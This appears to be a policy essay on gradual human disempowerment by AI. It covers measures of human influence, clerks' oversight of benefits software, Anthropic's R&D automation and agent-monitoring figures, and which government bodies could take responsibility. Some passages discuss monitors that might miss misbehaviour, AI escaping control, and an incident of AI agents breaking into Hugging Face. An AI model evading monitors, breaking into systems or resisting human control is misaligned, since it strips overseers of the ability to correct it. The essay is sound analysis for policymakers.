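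The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* tested a more emotional version on American voters, which described AI as working against the working man's liberty and worth, and as installing "a rich and powerful elite". It was one of the two statements with the highest net agreement. But it combines work, freedom, patriotism and resentment of the rich, so we can't tell which of these themes people agreed with. It also presents a villain, although gradual disempowerment can happen without one.

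Telling people they are losing political influence could also backfire. *Does Rhetoric About Political Inequality Reduce Citizen Engagement?* argues that people who hear that politicians ignore them may believe it and then see less point in taking part in politics. If that is right, a message about self-government should stress that voters can still change things. The risk is probably smaller with legislators, who have votes in parliament and usually like to hear that their decisions matter.

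Researchers could run a proper test cheaply by showing voters and legislators' staff either the story of the benefits office or a warning about jobs, then asking which of several measures they would pay for. Their choices would be more informative than a rating of how worried they felt. The researchers should ask again two months later, because the effect Battiston and colleagues found had disappeared by then.

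### How CBS News told the story

In October 2026 CBS News explained gradual disempowerment to a general audience using an invented company called Hammer Co. Its boss has known the workers' families for years, but has to replace everyone with robots once a rival does. The report extends the scenario to every company, until people have lost the skills to do the work or to check the systems that do it. It then discusses armies, taxes and democracy.

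Nobody in the story is wicked and no machine disobeys, yet a reader can see within a minute why good intentions wouldn't be enough, which is hard to show with such an abstract subject. But the story is about people losing their jobs, and the political part comes later without a story of its own, so many readers will probably remember it as a warning about unemployment. The headline also calls it a "doom scenario", which adds some of the drama of a warning about extinction.

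The remedies would not work well for Hammer Co. The report recommends tracking how much work AI takes over. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at Hugging Face, also recommends "strategic friction", which means keeping people involved at set steps even though it slows the work. If only Hammer Co. did this, its hammers would cost more and the rival would win.

Strategic friction suits a ministry much better than a company. A benefits office can't lose its claimants to a competitor, so a government can keep people at the important steps if it is willing to pay for them. It would make sense to set the story in a ministry when the audience is officials.

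### Familiar wordings may bring the wrong remedy

Warnings about jobs and children get attention because people can picture the harm, but each harm comes with a familiar remedy. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about a specific harm will lead to broader rules. For example, concern about what chatbots do to children might lead governments to require safety tests and independent audits and to impose legal liability, and those rules could later help prevent catastrophes. They acknowledge that a campaign could instead achieve only age limits or parental controls.

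Even the broader rules would do little about gradual disempowerment. For example, if an audit confirmed that the benefits software was accurate, the ministry would have a better excuse to stop checking it.

Retraining gives displaced workers back the power to strike as well as a wage, but only while employers still need people to do the work. A dispatcher who retrains as a nurse loses both again if AI later does most of the nursing.

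Because officials like retraining so much, an adviser could ask for a training budget that keeps the remaining clerks able to decide claims without the software, rather than for courses for clerks who have lost their jobs.

The opening words may also matter less than the request that follows. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment, all three statements, even the optimistic one, raised support for education and redistribution by similar amounts. People evidently didn't work out a remedy from the warning alone.

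Focus groups suggest that a speaker can combine wordings. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moving on to the Hugging Face break-in, and ending with future catastrophes. The firm found that this order worked with liberal and conservative men and women. Focus groups are small, so this finding is useful but only suggestive. For gradual disempowerment, a speaker could start with a constituent whose claim was rejected for reasons nobody in the department can explain, and then describe a department where nobody can explain any rejection.

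### What dramatic wordings can cost

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that when people who sell AI warn of extinction, they also advertise how powerful the technology is. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) says such warnings help with fundraising, because a dangerous technology sounds like one that only a few companies can build safely. It adds that they are a poor sales pitch to the public because they frighten customers.

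In Politico's September poll, about half of Americans thought AI executives sincerely believed their warnings, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing, according to Cumhuriyet's Turkish-language report *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. An adviser should probably quote scientists who have nothing to sell, and for gradual disempowerment, a retired head of a benefits office might be even better.

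A dramatic warning can also lose credibility if nothing visible happens. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) quotes a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". If this hasn't happened by 2031, the warning won't strictly have been wrong, but few people will remember that it only described a possibility. The warning might lose credibility even if people prevented the disaster. Engineers spent years repairing software that couldn't handle the year 2000, little went wrong on the day, and many people concluded that the danger had never been real.

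Sanders told the Senate that some people would call him an alarmist, and that he would "rather be safe than sorry". That is a reasonable answer if the precaution requires giving up little, but a ban on superintelligence might require giving up more. So far, events such as the Hugging Face break-in have made dramatic warnings easier to believe.

Tying gradual disempowerment too closely to those warnings could lead officials to neglect it. If companies learned to keep their agents under control, fear of rogue AI would fade, and officials who had heard of gradual disempowerment only as part of that danger might assume it had been solved too.

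An adviser who warns about self-government is less likely to raise a false alarm, because the warning doesn't depend on predicting a disaster. The adviser can say that a department is losing the ability to work without its software, which is either true or false today. But if the minister replies that the clerks could still manage without it, the adviser will need figures to show otherwise.

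## Measuring human influence so that a decline can be seen

Few governments collect the figures that would show whether a department could still manage without its software. These figures could settle an argument with a minister, and publishing them every year could also bring a slow change some of the attention that an accident brings to a sudden one.

A statistic published on a fixed day has a date, as an accident does, and it reaches ministers and the public at the same time. Suppose clerks in the benefits office properly read 95% of files in the first year, and the share falls by five percentage points a year. If the ministry had promised to keep the share at 80% or above, the 75% published for the fifth year would break that promise and give journalists something specific to ask about.

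One chart has already made a gradual trend in AI famous. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley with about 30 staff, tests AI models and plots the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long each task takes a human programmer. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that no other data about AI has caught the public's attention like this chart. But investors study it because they can profit from predicting where the line goes next, and a count of experienced caseworkers would not attract them.

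The chart also shows how a good measure can become unreliable. In early 2026 METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of about 12 hours, but the margin of error ran from 5 hours to 66 because the model could already solve some of the hardest tasks in the test (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). A measure of human influence could fail in a similar way. For example, a test of whether clerks notice the software's mistakes would stop working once the mistakes were too subtle for anyone in the office to recognise.

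### Counting the groups that can settle a decision

The most developed proposal for such a measure is *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), from the research organisation RAND. It uses social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions together. Its basic unit is the decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive.

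One proposal for measuring human influence is to track three things: how decisive coalitions are distributed (roughly, which groups can settle which decisions), how small the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them. The same proposal describes three ways AI can reduce human influence. In disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in the decision. In AI enfranchisement, AI systems gain a share of the deciding power. In agenda control, AI shapes which options reach the people who decide.

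Suppose a ministry has a board of five people who vote by majority on how to clear a backlog of disability claims. Any three who agree can decide the vote, and there are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the board has ten minimal decisive coalitions, all human.

If the ministry abolishes two of the seats, two votes out of three are enough. The minimal size falls from three to two, and the number of minimal coalitions falls from ten to three. The measure of size therefore detects this disenfranchisement.

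If the ministry instead gives the two seats to AI systems, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three members each. One has three people, six have two people and one AI, and three have one person and two AIs. The table shows what happens as the ministry hands over more seats.

| AI members out of five | All-human coalitions | Mixed coalitions | All-AI coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
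| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With two AI members, people still hold 60% of the votes, but they can win without an AI's support only if all three agree. A headcount would fall by one person at a time, while the possible coalitions change less evenly. The first AI seat removes six of the ten all-human groups of three, and all-AI groups appear only with the third AI seat and then multiply. Moon and Boudreaux want measures that can detect this kind of acceleration.

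Even the table overstates the influence of the people on the board, because it treats every member as independent. The two AI members might be copies of one model that always vote the same way. The six coalitions with exactly one AI could then never form. The AIs would need only one person's vote to win, and the people could defeat them only by voting unanimously. If the three people voted at random, each would have the deciding vote 25% of the time, compared with 37.5% on a board of five independent members. The AI pair would decide the result 75% of the time.

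### The end state

Moon and Boudreaux describe a formal end state for the loss of human influence, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. Every winning group must then include the whole coalition, so each of its members has a veto, and nobody outside it can affect any decision. They associate this point with irreversibility and suggest monitoring how far a society is from it.

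On its own, the definition covers some harmless cases. A jury of twelve that must be unanimous has a single minimal coalition, all twelve jurors, which is decisive for every verdict. Three generals who run a country by agreement also fit, although no AI is involved. Users of the measure would therefore need to know how large the last coalition is, whom it leaves out and whether its members are people.

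The definition also doesn't prove that the end state would last. Dictators have often lost power that their country's rules gave them for life. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, an interview on RAND's website, Boudreaux gives three reasons why people might not recover control: the AI systems would have to agree to return it, people might no longer have the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly and complicated. These predictions are reasonable but depend on evidence about institutions rather than on the mathematics of coalitions.

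### What a count of voters misses

Now suppose all five board members are people again. There are twenty possible ways to clear the backlog, and an AI system cuts them to three before the board meets. Each of the ten minimal coalitions still has three members, all of them human, so a count of voters would show full human control.

When the system cuts twenty options to a shortlist of three, the board compares only three of the 190 possible pairs. If the system chose the shortlist at random, it would leave out the board's favourite option 85% of the time. A good system would include the favourite much more often. A biased one might leave out every plan that involved hiring clerks and offer three ways of buying more software. The board's vote would still decide which software to buy, but the board couldn't choose to hire clerks instead.

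The coalition model can handle this in principle, because a group may be decisive for some choices and not others. An analyst who counted all twenty options would find that the AI system alone had decided the outcome for seventeen. But somebody has to keep a list of the rejected options, and no such list exists if the system invents the options as well as selecting them.

People need to be able to find out what an AI's shortlist left out. The shortlist itself isn't a new threat to self-government, since civil servants have always narrowed down options for ministers. For, say, one decision in ten, the ministry could ask a few officials to draw up their own shortlist before they saw the AI's. If the officials' lists kept including a kind of plan that the AI's never did, the board could ask why. The check would also keep some officials in practice at thinking of options.

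### What an office could record

Most public decisions aren't made by a board with a fixed number of votes, so an office needs simpler indicators. In the interview, Boudreaux suggests watching how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. The RAND report also suggests checking whether an organisation could go back to human decision-making.

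| Indicator | What the benefits office could record | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | The share of the software's decisions that clerks change | Good software needs few changes |
| Time | Minutes a clerk has for each file | Simple claims need little time |
| Scope | Which tasks the software does, and who decides each one | One important task can outweigh many small ones |
| Ability to return | How many claims staff decide correctly without the software | Staff can prepare for a test they expect |

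Some of the best data on these indicators come from programmers who use Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%. Experienced users were also more likely to let the agent act without asking for approval. They had stopped checking each action in advance and instead intervened when they saw something wrong. Looking only at approvals would suggest that they were giving up control, while looking only at interruptions would suggest that they were tightening it.

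Scope is also harder to interpret than it looks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people usually made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. A ministry could similarly distinguish software that works out what a claimant is owed under the rules from software that proposes new rules. But the study also found that the more expertise people had, the more work Claude did for each instruction. Delegating a lot can therefore be a sign of mastery, at least when the person, unlike a clerk with 72 seconds per file, has chosen the task and can judge the result.

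The four figures are most useful when the office collects them the same way for years. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control may decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have given up their authority. It suggests that long-term studies or methods similar to time-series forecasting might detect the decline earlier, once researchers have defined disempowerment more clearly. An office that starts measuring in 2030 won't know what its clerks could do in 2026, which is a good reason to start with rough indicators while researchers are still arguing over the definition.

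### Anthropic's figures for its own research

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published one of the few data series on how much work an organisation hands to AI. It estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. According to Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor*, "leads" means that Claude can take a task from a general request to a finished result while a person mainly reviews and approves the work.

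The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI. In Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, researchers divided the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 by how much they thought current AI automated it. On Anthropic's version of the scale, 0 means no AI involvement, 3 means AI does large parts of a task under close direction, 4 means it leads, and 5 means it works without any human in the loop. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic worked from internal records, including messages on the workplace chat service Slack. Anthropic's own AI models then rated the work.

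More than 90% of the work scored 3 or higher and none scored 5, so at least 64% must have scored exactly 3. These scores fit a company whose staff work with AI on nearly everything and have recently begun to hand over whole tasks, but they don't show that the staff have lost control of the research. People still approve the work, so a count of decisive coalitions might not have changed between February and August.

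A rising share can also exaggerate how much people have given up. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected that the fraction of work done by AI doesn't account for how AI changes which work a company chooses to do. Suppose people carry out 100 tasks a week and AI then makes another 35 worth doing. If the AI leads all 35, its share rises from zero to 26%, although people still do everything they did before. This effect is more limited in a benefits office, because the number of claims depends on the public.

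Anthropic also published figures on how it supervises its agents. About 30,000 of them were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agents carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. Software therefore did most of the overriding. The low block rate could mean that the agents behave very well or that the monitor misses a great deal.

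Park's (2026) detailed summary in Korean, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, lists what outsiders would need in order to check these figures. For the 26%, companies would need to use a common method, and a third party or another company's model would have to test the model that did the rating. For the monitor, Anthropic would have to publish how often the monitor catches known misbehaviour and let independent testers try to get past it.

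Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. In the autumn, METR assessed how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other AI developers move faster. Readers therefore know that an outsider checked, but can't repeat much of the check. A government would have less reason to redact such evidence, except perhaps in defence and intelligence, because a benefits office, for example, has no competitors to keep secrets from.

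The 26% figure got attention without an accident having to happen first. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported it on the day of release, and Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called it the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But it came out less than a week after the company's chief executive had called for a slowdown, when journalists were already looking for such stories. The same figure might have gone almost unnoticed a year earlier.

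A tax authority or benefits ministry could copy the method within a few months. It would list its tasks, have outsiders rate each one from 0 to 5 using a sample of records, and publish the results every year. It should also record whether staff could take each task back, which Anthropic's index does not cover.

### What RAND recommends

Moon and Boudreaux make four recommendations. Researchers should test how AI systems affect human decision-making, as they already test whether a model could help with a cyber attack. Policymakers should consider minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. Organisations and governments should track who belongs to decisive coalitions over time. They should also assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require keeping the necessary expertise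 and institutions. Boudreaux said in an interview that he and Moon were developing "agency audits" that could apply some of these recommendations to each new model.

Testing models in this way would be useful but limited, because the same model can help a well-staffed office but replace staff judgement in an overworked one. The audit would also have to examine the office using the model.

The minimum for human participation is the recommendation closest to a law. On the board with two AI members, requiring every winning group to include a person would change nothing, because all ten already do. A stronger rule could require a majority of the board and also a majority of its human members. The three groups of one person and two AIs would no longer win, leaving seven, each with at least two people. The AIs' votes would still count, but they could not pass a decision that most of the people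 opposed. Such a rule is easy to write for a board but much harder to write for a clerk who works alone with the software.

### When a person signs without judging

If software decides each claim and a clerk can object, the only decisive coalition is the software and the clerk together, because no decision goes out against the clerk's wishes. Counting the coalition's members would put human influence at 50%, but if the clerk never reads the files, the real figure is closer to zero.

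Programmers show how easily this happens. Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running most commands, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approved 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which acknowledges that most were probably for safe, routine commands. Anthropic then made automatic approval the default on several plans. It reports that this matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested, and that business customers who adopted it finished about 25% more changes to their code.

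Anthropic earns more when people use its agents more, but the result is plausible, and it counts against requiring a person in every decision. A tired clerk may only add delay. The best reply is that accuracy is only one reason to keep people involved. Moon and Boudreaux say that minimum levels of human involvement should reflect what each area needs for legitimacy and reversibility. Claimants may be entitled to have an accountable person decide, and the office may need staff who can take over later. Approval without thought serves neither purpose, so a legal minimum should require evidence of judgement as well as a signature.

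Having clerks decide a random 5% of claims from start to finish, without seeing the software's answer, would be better than having them approve every claim in a hurry. The office would then have a few hundred independent human decisions to compare with the software's, and its staff would keep their skills. Decisions on the other 95% would go out without a human check, which some claimants would reasonably dislike. A right to have a person decide the claim again would help them.

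### Why few overrides may be good news

A clerk who rarely overrules excellent software is doing the job well. Suppose two offices each handle 10,000 claims, and the clerks in each correct 100 of the software's mistakes. Both offices have an override rate of 1%, but if the software made 110 mistakes in one office and 1,000 in the other, the clerks caught 91% of the mistakes in the first and 10% in the second.

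The offices could tell these cases apart by planting errors. Each month, an office would add a few dozen files with deliberately wrong decisions to the clerks' queue and count how many the clerks found. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of ordinary luggage to see whether the screeners react. Planted errors must resemble real ones, and the test can't cover kinds of mistakes that nobody has thought of. It would still be informative, because clerks who miss obvious errors are unlikely to catch subtle ones.

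The office could measure its ability to return to human decisions by giving its clerks a random sample of old claims without the software's answers, which avoids switching off the system and making claimants wait. If 20 clerks can each decide 12 claims a day to a good standard, an office that receives 3,000 a day could decide 240 of them, or 8%, without AI. Whether 8% is enough depends on how quickly the ministry could train more people and how long claimants could wait, but a fall from 8% to 3% over four years would be strong evidence of a decline.

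### When the indicator becomes a target

Officials who know ministers will judge them by a number tend to improve the number. If a ministry required clerks to override 2% of automated decisions, they could meet the target by changing a few trivial details each day, without thinking about anyone's claim. If it set a minimum time per file, some clerks would just wait until the time had passed. A minister could also move the automated part of a service to a contractor, so that the department's own figures showed mostly human decisions.

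Officials can game any indicator, but some are harder to fake than others. Deciding an old claim correctly is hard to fake, especially if an outsider picks the sample and keeps the answers. The figures should also cover any part of the service that moves elsewhere, including to contractors. Officials would have less reason to cheat if governments attached no bonuses to the figures and used them to decide where to inspect first, although any minister who had promised a floor of 80% would still have a strong reason to avoid reporting 79%.

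Measurement also tends to favor what is easy to observe. Sharma and colleagues were interested in every form of disempowerment but studied how single conversations affect individuals, partly because researchers can observe those effects. An office might similarly publish excellent data on overrides and none on who drew up the options. Agenda control is the hardest of RAND's three mechanisms to observe, so it is the most likely to go unmeasured.

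### How much influence is enough?

Researchers disagree about what to measure. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) defines human power as the ability to attain a wide variety of goals, and contrasts its measure with an older one based on information theory. The paper leaves aside people's ability to influence other people, which is central to politics. If a whole population lived on dividends from automated firms, the paper's measure might show them as powerful, because they could attain many personal goals. RAND's measure would show them as powerless if they belonged to no decisive coalition.

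*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that there is no agreed scale for measuring both AI's capability and society's capacity to control it, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. It adds that a widening gap wouldn't by itself prove that control was inadequate, because existing safeguards might still be more than sufficient. A national index of human influence calls for the same caution, because it would have to set how many automated parking fines equal one automated decision to go to war, and statistics can't settle that. Separate figures for benefits, tax, policing and defence would be less misleading, and a particular minister could be held to account for each.

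The lack of an agreed minimum is a weaker objection than it seems, because legislatures often set such limits without a theory behind them. A vote in the House of Commons doesn't count unless at least 40 MPs take part, and nobody derived that number from a theory of democracy. A parliament could likewise require every benefits office to be able to handle its most urgent claims by hand, then adjust the requirement with experience. People who disagree about the right level can still agree that a department should publish its figures and explain any steady fall.

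## Which official bodies could take responsibility

Publishing a figure for how well a ministry could manage without its software achieves little unless somebody has to answer for it. In its emergency planning, Britain gives each kind of emergency a lead department, such as the health department for pandemics and the environment department for floods. Gradual disempowerment has no obvious lead. The science department deals with AI models, the welfare ministry decides benefit claims, the Cabinet Office looks after the civil service, and the Treasury gains the savings from automation but may lose income tax. An official in any of them could reasonably say that most of the problem belongs to another department.

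Taking responsibility for a risk requires a named body, a duty to report on the risk at fixed times, and a trigger, meaning a finding that obliges somebody to act. Without a trigger, the body could report accurately on a decline in human control for twenty years without anyone being obliged to respond.

### MI5 and the AI Security Institute

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, raised autonomous AI in his annual threat update on 16 October 2025, in a passage that the House of Lords Library reproduces. He spoke of "potential future risks" from systems that "may" evade human control, but gave no probability, said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios, and described himself as on the whole a tech optimist. This caution was sensible, because people are less likely to believe an intelligence chief who has exaggerated an earlier threat. He expected organisations such as MI5, the signals intelligence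 agency GCHQ and the AI Security Institute to be thinking deeply about the subject, but he named no lead organisation and did not commit MI5 to doing anything more.

MI5 would be poorly suited to take responsibility for gradual disempowerment. It mostly deals with people and states that intend harm, but no one intends harm when a benefits office automates its work. MI5 also works in secret, and a measure of how much a ministry depends on AI is useful mainly if the public can see it. Few people would want MI5 to monitor how civil servants make decisions.

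The AI Security Institute is the more natural candidate. It had roughly 100 staff in May 2026 and £360 million in government funding, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. The institute tests leading models before release, informs policymakers and pays for outside research. It has experts whom few other public bodies could recruit. But it does not approve or ban models, as Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* explains, so even an alarming result does not oblige anyone to act.

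The institute's access to models is also insecure, because it depends on voluntary agreements with the companies. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had tested them. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced in October that the institute was testing the latest generation, but acknowledged that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). The institute could examine a British benefits office without permission from the American government or AI companies, but it would need access to the office, which it has no general right to.

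The institute's duty to report is weak too. In July 2026, a parliamentary committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI, business and the future of the workforce, a subject close to gradual disempowerment. In a September letter that UK Parliament published, the committee complained that the institute had not confirmed the meeting for almost two months and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. This may have been just bad scheduling, but a legal duty to report on a fixed day would have prevented it.

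In January 2025 the government said it intended to put the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing, but the institute still describes itself as a directorate of the science department. That department also promotes the use of AI, so a finding that ministries depended too much on AI would embarrass the institute's minister.

LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) proposes making the institute a regulator that would enforce a ban on superintelligence. That would supply the missing trigger for AI companies. The companies might become less open with testers who could punish them, although a regulator could also require them to share what they now share voluntarily. Its powers would apply to companies that build AI, so they would not cover the benefits ministry, which only buys it.

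The Central AI Risk Function, a lesser-known body, has a more suitable remit. The science department set it up in autumn 2023 to coordinate work on reducing AI risks, including loss of control. A problem spread over several departments needs that kind of coordination. But a unit inside one department can't instruct another department's minister, and it has no obvious way to stop the welfare ministry from dismissing its last experienced caseworkers.

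### The prime minister's committee

Only the prime minister and Cabinet can settle a dispute of that kind, and they took on part of the job at the end of November 2026. The institute's directors warned about the pace of AI development in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), and Burnham read parts of the letter to senior MPs on 30 November. The directors believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes their view that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

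Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he admitted he had needed persuading to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now relieved he had. The institute had no formal way to trigger a government response, but its letter contributed to action at the top of government within days. That worked because this prime minister was willing to listen, and the next one may not be.

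The letter was about AI systems that build their successors with little or no human involvement. That combines the two pathways to losing control, because people would hand over the work voluntarily and might then face systems that resisted them. Burnham himself went further, saying that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". But the principle he asked other countries to adopt was that humans must keep control over AI systems. A government can control every AI system it owns and still lose the staff who could do the work without them.

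10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails that Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies, to agree on in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. An automated benefits office easily meets the first half of this guardrail, but it meets the second only if it has people who understand the rules and have time to read files. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and a standard on people's ability to step in could cover the users of AI as well as its developers.

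The committee is meant both to unlock AI's opportunities and to manage AI safely. Burnham's government also launched an AI Taskforce in July under Lord Vallance. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026), presents the taskforce as a way to put AI at the centre of government. It makes sense for the same ministers to weigh the savings and the dangers, because somebody has to trade them off. But Cabinet committees meet in private, and a new prime minister can abolish one without asking Parliament. The committee could decide what to do about a ministry's dependence on AI, but somebody outside the committee should publish the facts about that dependence.

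### Korea, the United States and the European Union

When South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, the government included loss of control in the institute's remit, alongside misuse and the technology's limitations. The remit is broad enough to let staff study people who stop checking AI, but it doesn't require them to.

The American equivalent has concentrated on weapons and hacking. In June 2025 the Commerce Department removed the word "safety" from its name and told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is President Trump's term for AI in general, so the new name is weak evidence of a wider mandate. The Associated Press puts the centre's budget at about $10 million a year, an eighth of the British institute's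 (*UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, WSOC-TV). A slow loss of expertise in federal agencies would be hard to present as the kind of demonstrable risk the centre was told to focus on.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose AI models under the European Union's AI Act. The companies must report serious incidents, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* notes that the code of practice that helps companies comply lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks they must assess. The code defines this risk as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model, so it covers active loss of control but would not cover an obedient model that nobody checks.

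A different part of the AI Act does cover the benefits office, because it classes software that assesses people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. The office would have to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, and the system's design would have to help them stay aware of automation bias. This is probably the closest any major law comes to addressing passive loss of control. But national authorities, rather than the AI Office, enforce most of these rules, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. Even once the rules apply, an office could comply by having three well-trained overseers and still be unable to handle its claims if the software failed.

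### Where two international reports place the problem

Governments have also set up bodies to advise them on AI, and how those bodies classify a risk can affect which officials read about it. World leaders at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit commissioned the International AI Safety Report. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate experts to advise on it, and staff at the AI Security Institute serve in its secretariat. The 2026 edition, by Bengio and colleagues, divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It covers loss of control under malfunctions and human autonomy under systemic risks, in separate sections that each end with challenges for policymakers.

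| Part of the problem | Where the 2026 edition puts it | Nearest British owner |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems evade oversight | Loss of control, under malfunctions | AI Security Institute |
| Clerks stop checking decisions | Human autonomy, under systemic risks | Each department, for its own staff |
| Workers lose bargaining power | Labour market impacts, under systemic risks | The departments for work and for business |
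| The state needs taxpayers less | No section of its own | The Treasury |

Gradual disempowerment is the combination of the last three, so no single chapter covers it. The closest passage is in the section on autonomy, where Bengio and colleagues write that individuals' losses of autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems until they cross a threshold and affect society as a whole. They call this "highly speculative" and point out that nobody has a method for detecting it.

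The writing group included Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, two of the researchers who introduced the term gradual disempowerment, so ignorance doesn't explain the gap. A review of evidence has good reason to cover a topic briefly when there is little evidence. But governments pay for evidence on risks that some official is responsible for. If no official is responsible for this one because the evidence is thin, the evidence is likely to stay thin. Bengio and colleagues can't solve this by telling a government whom to appoint, because they make no policy recommendations.

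The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities in AI safety, includes the slow scenario under loss of control (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). Citing Kulveit's paper, it says that AI systems could gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. It says that it would be valuable to understand how this would happen and to have an informed discussion of how people can keep meaningful control over institutions. The contributors include staff of the British and Korean institutes, the EU AI Office, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. At least some of the officials best placed to take up the subject are therefore contributors to a document that mentions it.

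The mention is two sentences long. The same document restates its priorities for policymakers, and the entry on loss of control covers models that hide their abilities, AI systems that supervise other AI systems, and outside access to the companies' most advanced work. Checking the AI supervisors addresses one kind of passive loss of control, inside the laboratories, but the entry omits gradual disempowerment in the wider society. The contributors excluded policy research from their scope, so they didn't suggest who should lead the discussion they wanted.

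### An emergency plan without an emergency

The British government has paid for a detailed plan on loss of control, which RAND Europe published in July 2025. According to the House of Lords Library's summary, RAND Europe recommends that governments and AI developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on the signs of it, so that they can detect an emergency. Developers should have clear procedures for escalation, and governments should consider compulsory reporting and protection for whistleblowers. Developers should also prepare rapid, flexible ways to contain a system.

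The plan would have been useful in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Afterwards, MPs had to write to the government to ask what reporting requirements existed, as their letter on the UK Parliament website shows. In October, 15 months after the plan was published, Narayan promised procedures for containing incidents involving AI agents and supporting the people affected, among other measures for such incidents, according to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*.

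In the benefits office, the plan would fail at the first step, because the software works and its developer would detect nothing. A clerk who approves 300 correct decisions a day would have no incident to report and no wrongdoing to expose, so nobody would escalate. Even if somebody did, containing the software would do more harm than leaving it on. An office that receives 3,000 claims a day and can decide 240 by hand would have 55,200 claims waiting after four working weeks. Like the shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act, the plan needs people who can take over, and a gradual handover erodes their skills.

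The same steps could still work if the signal were a trend. The office would detect the problem by testing its caseworkers on old claims every year. If the share of claims it could handle by hand fell to a set level, its head would have to tell Parliament. Containment would then mean recruiting caseworkers and pausing further automation, while the existing software kept running. Recruiting and training take time, so the set level has to be above the minimum the office needs. If the office must be able to handle at least 4% of claims by hand, loses one percentage point a year, and takes two years to train new caseworkers, it must start recruiting at 6%.

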